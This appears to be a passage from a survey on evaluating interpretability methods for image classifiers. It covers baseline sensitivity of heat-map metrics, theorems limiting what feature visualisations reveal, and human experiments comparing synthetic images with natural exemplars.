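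The complaint about falsifiability is partly out of date. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that studies that intervene on a network's internals come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, and that their hypotheses range from weakly to moderately falsifiable. It adds that a properly falsifiable claim would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for success, and that current causal methods face structural limits on all three.

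### Local scores lack an answer key too

The missing input is only part of the problem, because heat maps have an input and still lack a ground truth. The input makes tests of heat maps easy to run, but it doesn't make those tests valid. Gevaert and colleagues say that evaluating heat maps is very difficult because nobody has a set of "perfect" importance scores to compare them with.

The deletion test shows why. The network needs a number for every pixel, so a researcher can't simply remove one and has to substitute another value, known as the baseline. The choice of baseline can change the result. Take the unit with activation 3x₁ + 4x₂ again, at the input (0.9, 0.5). If the baseline is zero, removing x₁ lowers the activation by 2.7 and removing x₂ lowers it by 2.0, so x₁ is more important. If the baseline is the average input, say (0.8, 0.1), removing x₁ lowers the activation by 0.3 and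 removing x₂ lowers it by 1.6, so x₂ is more important. Neither baseline is wrong, because the first measures the effect of setting an input to zero and the second measures the effect of setting it to its average.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 heat-map methods on over 2,000 photographs, using baselines such as zeros, average values, added noise and shuffled patches. The methods' ranking on the Deletion metric changed greatly with the baseline. They also showed that the problem arises even in linear models. The best ranking of features depends on each weight multiplied by its input when zeros replace the removed features, but only on the weights when the researcher adds uniform noise instead.

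Insertion rankings were more stable, but because insertion mostly measures how the network handles strange images rather than how good the explanation is. It starts from an image that consists entirely of baseline, and about 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the network's training data. For most of the baselines, the classifier confidently assigned a class even to an image that contained nothing else. Filling the gap with realistic content creates another problem, because it can restore the feature that was removed. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, a program may fill in the removed snow with more snow.

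Scores also depend on other choices. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists the size of the removed patches and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one. Different metrics can also rank methods in opposite orders. In one comparison on ImageNet photographs in *DeepFaith* (2025), Guided Backprop does far better than Grad-CAM on Insertion (0.853 against 0.353), but Grad-CAM does better on Deletion, where lower is better (0.270 against 0.365).

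Such disagreements need not come from careless measurement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that assign importance scores, describes two tests on selected parts of an input. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the researcher deletes those parts, and sufficiency is the drop when she keeps only those parts. Suppose again that a photograph has a "dog" probability of 0.90, and compare two explanations:

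| Parts marked as important | Probability with only these parts | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without these parts | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzzle | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Ears, eyes and collar | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The muzzle ranks higher on sufficiency but lower on comprehensiveness. The figures are fictitious, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between these two metrics, and between each of them and a third. They trace the conflict to the word "faithful", which doesn't specify whether an explanation should identify enough evidence for the prediction or all the evidence the prediction depends on. Much the same question arises when a feature visualisation shows one of several things that activate a unit.

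The objection to using activation as a score also applies to local scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) ranks features by optimising the Insertion and Deletion curves directly, so a good result on those curves is expected and is little evidence that the ranking is faithful in any other sense. Good scores also don't guarantee that an explanation is useful. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found that three common metrics, all based on whether a heat map overlaps with a box people drew around the object, correlated poorly with how accurately people judged the classifier's labels.

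The comparison between local and global explanations is therefore less one-sided than the number of metrics suggests. Researchers know about the baseline problem because the deletion test takes little enough compute to repeat thousands of times with different settings. Picard and colleagues computed more than 20,000 heat maps for their experiments. A similar flaw in a test of feature visualisations would be harder to notice, because few people have run such a test.

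Picard and colleagues' own remedy is to create the baseline with feature visualisation. They synthesise an image that brings the activations in the network's second-last layer as close to zero as possible. This baseline removed information more effectively than the others while staying closer to the training data. They acknowledge, citing Geirhos and colleagues, that the search cannot guarantee the best possible image, so a heat map's score would depend partly on how well the feature visualisation had worked.

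## What theory says a maximum can reveal

Even if a search always found the image that activates a unit most strongly, most of the unit's behaviour would remain unknown. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the location of a function's peak puts almost no limits on its values elsewhere, and they build on this to prove theorems about what a person can infer from a visualisation.

### The formal result

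They treat a unit as a function a that takes an image x and returns an activation. Each of the image's d pixel values lies between 0 and 1, and so does the activation after rescaling. The visualisation consists of the function's two extremes and their locations:

Φ(a) = (x_min, x_max, a_min, a_max)

Here x_max is the image that activates the unit most and a_max is the resulting activation, while x_min is the image that activates it least and a_min is the resulting activation. Most published visualisations show less than this, often only an approximation of x_max.

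A decoder is any rule that turns Φ(a) into a predicted activation for every possible image. It can be a person who looks at the pictures and guesses, or a computer program. Geirhos and colleagues allow any rule, including one that uses background knowledge, and judge it by its largest error over all images.

One decoder ignores the pictures and always predicts the midpoint, (a_min + a_max)/2. Since no activation lies outside the extremes, this prediction is off by at most half the range, (a_max − a_min)/2 (Proposition 1). For example, if a unit's activations run from 0.2 to 0.8, a prediction of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.3.

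According to Theorem 1, for many classes of functions, no decoder can guarantee that its largest error will be less than half the range. A class is a set of functions that share a property, and it represents what the person already knows about the unit. For any decoder and any function a in the class, some function a′ in the same class has the same visualisation and gives the decoder a largest error of at least that size. Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the decoder only has to tell whether a(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Unless a is constant, there is again a function with the same visualisation for which the decoder gets some image wrong.

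Two functions of a single input x between 0 and 1 show why. The first joins the points (0, 0), (0.05, 0.95) and (1, 1) with straight lines, so it rises steeply and then almost levels off. The second joins (0, 0), (0.95, 0.05) and (1, 1) in the same way, so it stays low and then rises steeply near the end. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5 the first is about 0.974 and the second about 0.026.

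A decoder receives the same visualisation for both functions, so it must make the same prediction for both. Whatever it predicts at x = 0.5, its two errors add up to at least 0.95, so one of them is at least 0.47. Moving the corners closer to the ends brings this lower bound as close as one likes to 0.5, which is half the range. A decoder that only has to choose between "closer to the maximum" and "closer to the minimum" is still wrong about one of the two functions. Much the same is true at every input from 0.05 to 0.95, because the functions are about 0.95 apart throughout that interval.

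Both functions are simple. They rise steadily, and a tiny neural network can compute either one with two ReLUs, which are common components that output max(0, z) for an input z. The first function, for example, is approximately 19 · max(0, x) − 18.95 · max(0, x − 0.05).

### What prior knowledge would help

The table lists the classes that Geirhos and colleagues considered. "No" means that no decoder can guarantee a correct answer for every function in the class.

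| What the person knows about the unit | Can she predict a(x), even roughly? | Can she tell whether a(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that fits some set of data as well as possible | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known limit (Lipschitz) | No | Only if the limit is low |
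| It consists of straight or flat pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| Raising the inputs never lowers the activation, or never raises it (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is bowl-shaped or straight (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
| It is affine with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The third row addresses the hope that training rules out awkward functions. For either function in the example, we can construct data that the function fits perfectly by drawing x at random and labelling it "yes" with probability a(x). Training alone therefore does not rule out such functions, although data of this kind may look nothing like a collection of photographs.

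A limit on steepness helps a little. Suppose the activation a(x) has its minimum of 0 at x = 0 and its maximum of 1 at x = 1, and can change by at most 1.5 times the change in x. Then a(0.1) is at most 0.15 and a(0.9) is at least 0.85, but a(0.5) could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. If the limit is 2 or more, a(0.5) could be anything from 0 to 1. Adversarial examples show that image classifiers tend to be steep in this sense, since changes too small to see can greatly alter their outputs.

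Convexity also helps a little. The functions x and max(0, 2x − 1) are both convex and have the same extremes, but at x = 0.5 they differ by only half the range. So the guaranteed error for convex functions is a quarter of the range instead of half.

The last three rows show how quickly the problem grows with the number of inputs. An affine function of one input is a straight line, so the two points provided by the extremes are enough to determine it. With two inputs, the function is a plane, which takes three points to determine, and the extremes still provide only two.

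For example, suppose a unit's activation is a(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, where x₁ is the amount of fur in an image and x₂ the number of eyes, both scaled from 0 to 1, and w is between 0 and 1. Whatever w is, the activation has its minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and its maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) it equals w. The image that maximises the activation is full of both fur and eyes. It looks the same for a unit with w = 0.95, which hardly responds to eyes, and for a unit with w = 0.05, which hardly responds to fur. Unit 143 in GoogLeNet may be an example, since its ordinary visualisation shows eyes although the unit seems to respond mostly to fur.

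The paper's appendix says that a person can recover an affine function exactly if its minimum is at (0, 0), because the minimum reveals the constant term. The example shows that this is wrong when the maximum is at (1, 1). The "no" in the table is still correct, because its proof uses a different pair of functions, x₁ and 1 − x₂. Both have a minimum at (0, 1) and a maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0.

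If a unit were an affine function of all the pixel values in a photograph, the images that maximise and minimise its activation would show the sign of each weight, because the search pushes every pixel to one end of its range. The two activation values would add only two sums, the constant plus all the positive weights and the constant plus all the negative weights.

This depends on limiting each pixel separately. When the limit applies to the overall length of x, as in the earlier example of 3x₁ + 4x₂, the best input has the same proportions as the weights. A penalty has a similar effect. If the search maximises w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ − (x₁² + x₂²), the peak is at (w/2, (1 − w)/2), so anyone who knows the penalty can work out w. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty could make visualisations of affine functions reliable. Units deep inside a network are not affine, so this doesn't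 directly apply to them.

### How much a worst case shows

The theorems rule out a guarantee. They don't show how often a person who looks at a real visualisation would be misled. Each "no" in the table means that for every function there is a troublesome partner with the same visualisation, and the partner may be one that training never produces. (A stronger theorem, in which the decoder fails on every function, is impossible, because a decoder can always be right by luck about one function for each visualisation.)

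Geirhos and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out that their counterexamples are very simple functions and that they could easily construct many more. Ordinary training could therefore learn such functions, but nobody knows how likely this is. Finding out would require a detailed understanding of which networks emerge from training on realistic data, and they leave the question as an open problem.

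In experiments, people predict activations from feature visualisations better than chance. This is compatible with the theorems, because human guesses may suit the functions that training tends to produce. Geirhos and colleagues reply that an observer who does well on some functions must do badly on others, and has no known way to tell in advance which kind she is looking at. This is true of the whole class of functions, but it matters in practice only if some of the functions she would get wrong occur in real networks. Geirhos and colleagues altered the visualisations of real image classifiers with little or no change in how the networks classified ordinary photographs (one network's accuracy went from 69.1% to 68.7%). Misleading visualisations are therefore possible in practical networks, at least when somebody creates them deliberately.

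Summaries of the result differ in strength. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) accurately reports that feature visualisations cannot guarantee an understanding of the model. A conference poster by Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues states that feature visualisation "cannot be used to understand" a function without very strong additional knowledge. This is more than the theorems establish, because a method without a guarantee may still work most of the time. The poster's practical advice is more moderate. It recommends using visualisations to explore a network and generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

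Theorem 2 shows that feature visualisation does not guarantee that a person can tell even whether a new image will activate a unit strongly. This matters because critics could also object that predicting a unit's activation on every image is more than anyone expected of the method. Erhan and colleagues suggested in 2009 only that the maximising pattern "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", and Olah and colleagues wrote that feature visualisation would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. But Olah and colleagues also wrote that it answers questions about what a network is looking for, and a person who knows this about a unit should at least be able to recognise which new images will activate it strongly.

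### What a reader may have besides the extremes

The theorems apply to a person who sees only the extremes. Researchers often have more, such as a set of diverse images or the photographs that activate a unit most. In the example with fur and eyes, knowing the activation for one extra image with fur and no eyes would reveal w.

A few extra images may not be enough for more complex functions. Geirhos and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that the theorems extend to collections of top-activating photographs, because two simple functions can have the same five or ten local peaks and still behave very differently near them. If so, natural exemplars have no theoretical advantage over synthetic images here, but they have a practical one because the network processes them as it does other photographs and may process synthetic images differently.

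Knowing the architecture might also help. The theorem for neural networks sets no limit on their size, so it leaves open what someone could infer from knowing the exact number of layers and units. A researcher who also has the weights can compute the activation for any image, but she can't understand millions of weights by looking at them, which is why she wanted a picture.

Gradient ascent, the search used in practice, can also miss the maximum. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) shows that this can happen even with very simple functions. In one example, pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white) and the activation is the sum of max(0, x_i) over all pixels. An all-white image maximises this sum, but the gradient is zero for any pixel that starts below 0, so the search never changes that pixel.

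Linse and colleagues then changed how the search computes gradients in ResNet18, an image classifier. After 500 steps without any penalty or transformation, the class units' average activation was about 330, up from about 300 with the usual search. With slight blurring and rotation, it was about 130, up from 100. The usual search had therefore stopped well short of the maximum. A person who looks at its result may not even know the maximum, though the theorems assume that they do.

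### Evidence from real units

Several experiments address the question that the worst-case theorems leave open, namely how much a maximum leaves out in networks that people actually use. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the channels of ResNet-50, another image classifier, one at a time by setting their activations to zero. For each photograph, they recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. They then calculated how much of a channel's total effect came from the photographs that activated it most:

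| Photographs included | Average share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The top 100 photographs each contribute, on average, more than seven times as much to a typical channel's effect as an average photograph, but almost all of the effect comes from the rest. The effect is somewhat more concentrated in the last group of layers, where the top 10% of photographs account for 39.4% of it.

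This would do little harm if moderate activations had the same causes as strong ones, and sometimes they nearly do. One channel in the last group of layers responds to birds at most levels of activation, although the kinds of bird differ. Another responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a faithful picture of its maximum would not reveal the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that high activations are not a reliable guide to lower ones, but these two examples don't show how common each pattern is.

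*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a related test that masked only the activations within a given range. Masking lower ranges changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the highest. However, some groups of activations had much the same labels in most neurons, such as "sky or blue", and seemed to serve no specific purpose, so a picture that omits them loses little.

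*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes assigning concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation rather than to whole neurons. For each concept, the method computes the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations and assigns the concept a band around the mean. If a hypothetical neuron's activations averaged 9 for snow and 4 for dogs, the two concepts would get separate bands. Activation maximisation targets only the highest activations, so it would probably show snow.

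The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet. Two of them, Zimmermann and Brendel, had measured in a separate study with Klein how well people could predict these units' activations. Geirhos and colleagues started the search from each unit's 20 top-activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps, which would be zero for an affine unit. Units whose gradients changed direction less at the very start were easier to interpret (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001).

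Over all 512 steps the correlation shrank to −0.13 and was no longer significant. A second measure, the distance of the search path from a straight line, was almost uncorrelated with interpretability (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues examined many path lengths and only the first few steps gave a significant result, so the finding could easily be a fluke. They also call it preliminary.

### Guarantees from random inputs

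Later theory shows that guarantees are possible for a different kind of explanation, a label such as "dog" chosen for a unit from a fixed list. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) also uses a different standard, the similarity between the label and the unit. One simple measure of similarity is accuracy, the share of images on which the unit counts as active if the label applies and inactive if it doesn't.

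Researchers can only estimate this share from a sample of images. Yan and colleagues prove that if the n images are a random sample and the list contains |C| labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ every label's estimated accuracy is within r of its true accuracy, where

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023. A method that picks the label with the highest estimated accuracy therefore picks one whose true accuracy is within 2r, or 4.6 percentage points, of the best label's. This bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images.

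This doesn't contradict Geirhos and colleagues, because the evidence here is the unit's response to random inputs instead of its extremes, and the standard is average agreement instead of accuracy on every possible input. For example, the two functions that shared a minimum and a maximum are about 0.95 apart on nine-tenths of the interval, so a single random input would tell them apart nine times out of ten.

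The guarantee also concerns only the best label on the list, which may still describe the unit badly, and it holds only for images from the same source as the sample. Accuracy can be misleading for rare concepts. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, the unit is active on 5% of images and the concept appears in 0.1%. The two agree on 95% of images, mostly because the unit is inactive and the concept is absent, yet only 1.8% of the images that activate the unit contain the concept.

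Other similarity measures avoid this but need more data. Intersection over union divides the number of images where the unit is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. In this simulation, only about 500 of 10,000 images would count towards this measure, and r would rise from 0.023 to about 0.10.

The same kind of calculation applies to a person who uses a feature visualisation to predict activations. If she judges whether each of 185 random photographs activates a unit above some level, the share she gets right will be within 10 percentage points of her true accuracy with 95% confidence, whatever function the unit computes. But if only 5% of photographs activate the unit that strongly, she could be right 95% of the time by always answering "no".

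## Experiments in which people predict activations

If a picture explains a unit, a person who has studied the picture should be able to predict how the unit responds to new images. To test this with a forced-choice task, the researcher shows the person two new images, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it less, and asks which is which. A person who guesses or always gives the same answer is right half the time.

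### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments of this kind, with 10 and 23 participants. The units were whole channels of GoogLeNet (also known as Inception V1), and the synthetic images came from Olah and colleagues' method.

For example, the synthetic images for channel 720, in one of the network's last layers, contain bird-like shapes. A participant sees nine synthetic reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible. Two photographs, the query images, appear between the two groups. Suppose they show a heron and a lorry. The participant decides that the heron has more in common with the strongly activating images and clicks a number from 1 to 3 next to it to show her confidence. The screen then reveals the right answer. All ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly for this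 channel.

In other trials, participants saw either natural exemplars (here, the photographs that activate the channel most and least) or no reference images. Borowski and colleagues had intended the natural exemplars as a simple baseline. The first experiment covered 45 channels, five from each of nine blocks of layers. Each participant saw every channel under all three conditions, with different query photographs each time.

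Participants chose correctly in 82% (±4 percentage points) of trials with synthetic images and 92% (±2) of trials with natural exemplars, where the margins are two standard errors. Without reference images, they scored close to 50%.

Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. On this crude model, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with natural exemplars.

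Participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with natural exemplars than with synthetic images, and rated themselves "very confident" much more often. The accuracy advantage of natural exemplars held in most layers of the network.

In the second experiment, which used 80 randomly chosen channels, Borowski and colleagues varied how many reference images people saw and whether these included weakly activating ones. These variations matter because publications often show a single, strongly activating image per unit.

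| Experiment | Reference images in each trial | Correct with natural exemplars | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 92% | 82% |
| Second | Nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 91% | 72% |
| Second | One strongly activating | 73% | 64% |

The abstract of Borowski and colleagues' paper gives 65% accuracy for a single synthetic image. Natural exemplars did better than synthetic images under all four schemes they tried, and people gained more from additional photographs than from additional synthetic ones. With one synthetic image, the guessing model implies that people knew the answer in only 28% of trials.

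With the same number of reference images, the score for synthetic images fell by ten points between the two experiments, while the score for photographs hardly changed. The 82% for synthetic images in the first experiment is therefore probably somewhat high for a typical channel.

Weakly activating reference images probably account for some of the correct answers. Several participants said these images were important to their decisions. If one query photograph clearly resembled the weakly activating images, they could pick the other by elimination, without understanding what the channel responds to. Readers of a paper that shows only maximally activating images can't do this.

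### Who took part and which channels they saw

In the second experiment, experts and lay people were similarly accurate (p = 0.44). Ten of the 23 participants were experts, meaning that they at least knew convolutional networks. Both groups did better with natural exemplars. Borowski and colleagues also divided the experts by how well they knew feature visualisation. With synthetic images, accuracy fell with expertise in the first experiment and rose with it in the second. Some of these subgroups contained only one person, so these trends are weak evidence.

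The comparison of hand-picked and random channels is less clear than Borowski and colleagues' conclusion suggests. People did slightly better on the nine hand-picked channels. The difference was not significant in separate tests for synthetic images (p = 0.18) and natural exemplars (p = 0.59), but it was significant when both were analysed together (p = 0.035). Hand-picking may therefore have a small effect, but it doesn't explain why people did better with natural exemplars than with synthetic images, because they also did so on the hand-picked channels.

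The channels that everyone got right tended to respond to clear shapes or to recognisable things, such as dogs or food. On one difficult channel, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic images and nine with photographs, and on another these scores were reversed. So photographs are not the better explanation for every unit, although ten answers per channel are too few to tell how often synthetic images are better. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that participants often surprised them by finding the right photograph, and that they could not say how the participants had done it.

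Participants also rated how intuitive the synthetic images were as explanations of the photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was about neutral and varied widely between people, even though all three channels they rated had been chosen as interpretable. After the second experiment, ratings had improved significantly for only one of the three. Some participants found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret, and four said their gut feeling was more reliable than longer thought. People can evidently get useful information from images they don't find intuitive.

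### Objections to the photograph task

Borowski and colleagues chose query photographs with extreme activations. They ranked 50,000 photographs by activation and drew all the strongly activating ones from the top 200, or 0.4%. In Theorem 2 of Geirhos and colleagues, the observer has to tell whether any given image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues call the task with extreme photographs an easier version of this one.

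Borowski and colleagues deliberately chose extremes to estimate an upper bound on how helpful the images are. This limits what the 82% shows, because people who can recognise photographs from the top 0.4% may know little about the weaker responses, which Oikarinen and Weng found to make up most of a typical channel's effect in ResNet-50.

Another objection is that natural exemplars have an unfair advantage because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to account for how a network responds to natural inputs. They add that, according to proponents, synthetic images show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to because they don't have to look natural. If so, people who see them should make better predictions about photographs.

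This answers the objection if the question is which images help people predict responses to photographs. It doesn't show that people who saw natural exemplars understood the units better. Suppose a channel responds to beaks and its top photographs show birds on branches. The strongly activating query photograph comes from the same end of the activation range, so it probably also shows a bird on a branch. A participant who thinks the channel detects branches will still choose correctly. A synthetic image that shows only beaks would be a more accurate explanation but might produce a lower score.

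The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so people may have been comparing an extreme version of a feature with an ordinary one. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once the synthetic images matched the photographs' activation. The resulting images looked no more natural, had much less colour contrast and showed almost nothing meaningful. Matching the activations therefore seems unlikely to make synthetic images as helpful as photographs, although they did not test these images on participants.

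Samples of 10 and 23 people are small, even though each person completed many trials. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues repeated the comparison online with 260 crowdworkers and nine of the original channels. They chose the number of participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. The crowdworkers were right in 84 ± 3% of trials with natural exemplars and 65 ± 3% with synthetic images.

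The direction of the result is therefore well established for this network and this method, but the size of the gap is less certain, at 10, 19 and 19 points in the three experiments. Both scores were lower online than in the first experiment, possibly because crowdworkers were less careful than people in a laboratory. Each crowdworker also saw only one kind of reference image. In the first laboratory experiment, people saw the same channels with both kinds, so some may have remembered the photographs when they reached the synthetic images.

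The research teams overlap, so the replication is not independent. But the researchers chose the natural exemplars as a baseline and say they were surprised when it performed best.

### Choosing between two occlusions

Proponents of feature visualisation argue that synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond. Photographs can't do this so easily, because features such as dogs' eyes and dogs' faces usually occur together. Several reviewers and listeners raised related questions about the photograph task, so Zimmermann and colleagues designed a second task. They reasoned that a person who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how covering part of an image affects the response.

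Participants learned the task through an example that used channel 720, which responds to birds. They saw nine reference images that activate the channel strongly, next to a photograph of a dog, a bird and some water. Below the photograph were two copies of it, one with a square covering the bird and the other with a square covering the dog. Participants read that a machine "favours" some images, and had to choose which of the two copies it favours more. The right answer was the copy with the bird still visible.

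In the main trials, a program tried every possible position for a square in a photograph and kept the two that left the activation lowest and highest. If the whole photograph had an activation of 10, and the first square reduced it to 4 and the second to 9, the right answer would be the second copy, and the difference between the copies would be half the original activation. Each square measured 90 × 90 pixels, about 16% of the image, and had the average colour of the pixels it covered.

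Zimmermann and colleagues tested 18 channels, all from the first laboratory experiment. They took the photographs from about 600,000 of ImageNet's training images, again choosing those that activated the channels most. Participants saw one of five kinds of reference image:

- nine synthetic images
- nine natural exemplars
- five natural exemplars and four synthetic images
- nine natural exemplars that were blurred except for the patch that mattered most to the channel
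- none

The experiment involved 323 crowdworkers and two experts, the paper's first two authors. The analysis included 50 crowdworkers for each kind of reference image, all of whom had passed five checks set in advance, such as getting at least two of three obvious trials right.

The crowdworkers chose correctly in 67% of trials with synthetic images according to the paper's text, or 68% according to its abstract. They scored 66% to 67% with the three alternatives and 60% without reference images. Having reference images made a statistically significant difference, but which kind they had did not.

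The 60% shows that people could often guess which part of a photograph mattered without knowing anything about the channel. Zimmermann and colleagues tested how accurate simple rules would be. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible was right in 63% of trials, averaged over three authors who marked the main objects by hand. Another rule, based on the assumption that covering a plain area such as blue sky has little effect, also reached 63%.

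The first of these rules may do even better. When Zimmermann and colleagues combined the three authors' judgements by majority vote, its accuracy rose to 70%, slightly higher than the crowdworkers' accuracy with any reference images. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, while the crowdworkers' results are averages of individual scores. Still, a rule that ignores the channel does about as well as people who have seen an explanation of it.

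The two experts had designed the task and saw the same photographs repeatedly, yet they scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers. Lack of effort or understanding is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores. The crowdworkers also seem to have taken the task seriously, since they spent about four to nine seconds on each trial and took longer when they had reference images.

Zimmermann and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa to measure how often participants gave the same answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. No average kappa was above 0.40. People who saw synthetic images agreed with one another less than people who saw natural exemplars, which suggests that they interpreted the synthetic images in different ways.

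Accuracy depended more on the channel than on the kind of reference image. People did very well on a channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but worse than chance on one in an early layer. They also tended to do better when the two copies' activations differed more. For many photographs this difference was small, although Zimmermann and colleagues had placed the squares to make it as large as possible.

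### Why the two tasks give different results

In the photograph task, crowdworkers did far better with natural exemplars than with synthetic images (84% against 65%). In the occlusion task, they did about equally well with either. Their score with synthetic images was almost the same in both tasks, so the gap disappeared mostly because they scored lower with natural exemplars in the occlusion task.

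One likely reason is that participants shown natural exemplars can no longer rely on features that accompany the one the channel detects. In the photograph task, a participant who wrongly thinks that a beak channel detects branches can still pick the right photograph. In the occlusion task, both copies show the same bird on the same branch. She will choose the copy in which the branch is visible, and will be wrong if the other copy leaves the beak uncovered. General resemblance to the reference images no longer helps either, because the two copies resemble them about equally.

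Zimmermann and colleagues checked a related possibility, that participants were simply recognising object classes. In the occlusion experiment, few of the natural exemplars had the same class label as the query photograph. Photographs with different labels can still share a background or a colour, so this check doesn't exclude the explanation above.

The occlusion task also leaves less room for any explanation to help. People scored 60% without reference images, and even the experts did not get far above 67%. If people guess whenever they don't know the answer, reference images increased the share of trials in which they knew it from 20% to about 34%. An effect this small makes a difference between two kinds of reference image hard to detect. The margins on the individual scores were 3 to 5 points, so the experiment could have missed a difference of about five points in either direction between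 synthetic images and natural exemplars.

The squares were too large to test the most precise claims about synthetic images. If a synthetic image shows that a channel responds to a dog's eye and not to its whole face, knowing this doesn't help a person predict the activation when the square covers both. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using squares of fixed size and shape limits the test's precision, and they suggest more complex interventions for later work. A square may also alter the photograph in ways unrelated to the object it hides. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found that the network's top five predictions before and after the covering overlapped for 97.8% of the images, so the squares did not usually change the network's overall response drastically.

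Even so, the result counts against the claim that synthetic images are especially good at showing causes. Zimmermann and colleagues designed the task to reward knowledge of causes, and people who saw synthetic images did no better than people who saw photographs. The two kinds of image may still differ in how informative they are, but any advantage of synthetic images was too small to detect with squares of this size.

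Geirhos and colleagues write that both papers found natural exemplars more interpretable. This is true of the photograph task and its online replication, but not of the occlusion task. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that people do worse with synthetic images because the network processes these differently from photographs in most of its layers. If this were the main reason, one might expect people to do worse with synthetic images in the occlusion task too, although the difference could have been too small to detect.

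### Newer methods and other networks

Both studies tested Olah and colleagues' 2017 method on GoogLeNet. Borowski and colleagues left open whether their results hold for other visualisation methods, and Zimmermann and colleagues recommended tests on other networks. They let each person see only one kind of reference image partly so that others could add new methods without repeating the whole experiment. (Zimmermann later extended the photograph task to many more networks.)

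GoogLeNet may be a favourable case for the 2017 method. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the method fails on modern classifiers however many random transformations the search uses. Its images for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do, which makes the images hard to interpret. They did not see this excess in some older networks. Their own method, MACO, prevents it by fixing the magnitudes of the frequencies. MACO also produces a mask that fades out the parts of the image that mattered least during the search.

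*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO on three networks that closely follows Zimmermann and colleagues' design. The 174 participants, recruited online, saw images from the 2017 method, MACO images with or without the mask, or no reference images. Both the kind of image and the network had a significant effect on how often people chose the right query image. The effect of the network confirms that results from one network may not carry over to another.

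The thesis also questions whether single neurons are the right units to test, because many neurons are polysemantic. Polysemanticity could lower the scores for both synthetic images and natural exemplars, so it doesn't explain why natural exemplars did better in the photograph task.

Görgün and colleagues used a similar design in 2025 to test their method, VITAL, with 42 participants. They described the task as predicting how changes such as occlusions affect parts of a network. They randomly chose four class units and nine internal units from ResNet-50.

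| Method | Correct on class units | Correct on inner units | Average confidence on inner units (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| Olah and colleagues' method | 90.5% | 87.3% | 2.05 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |

DeepInversion, which can visualise only class units, matched VITAL on these. For the inner units, the percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, of which 120 were correct for VITAL, 112 for MACO and 110 for the 2017 method. VITAL's lead of eight answers over MACO is suggestive, but MACO's lead of two over the 2017 method could easily be due to chance. There were only nine inner units, so a few that happened to suit one method could also have changed the order.

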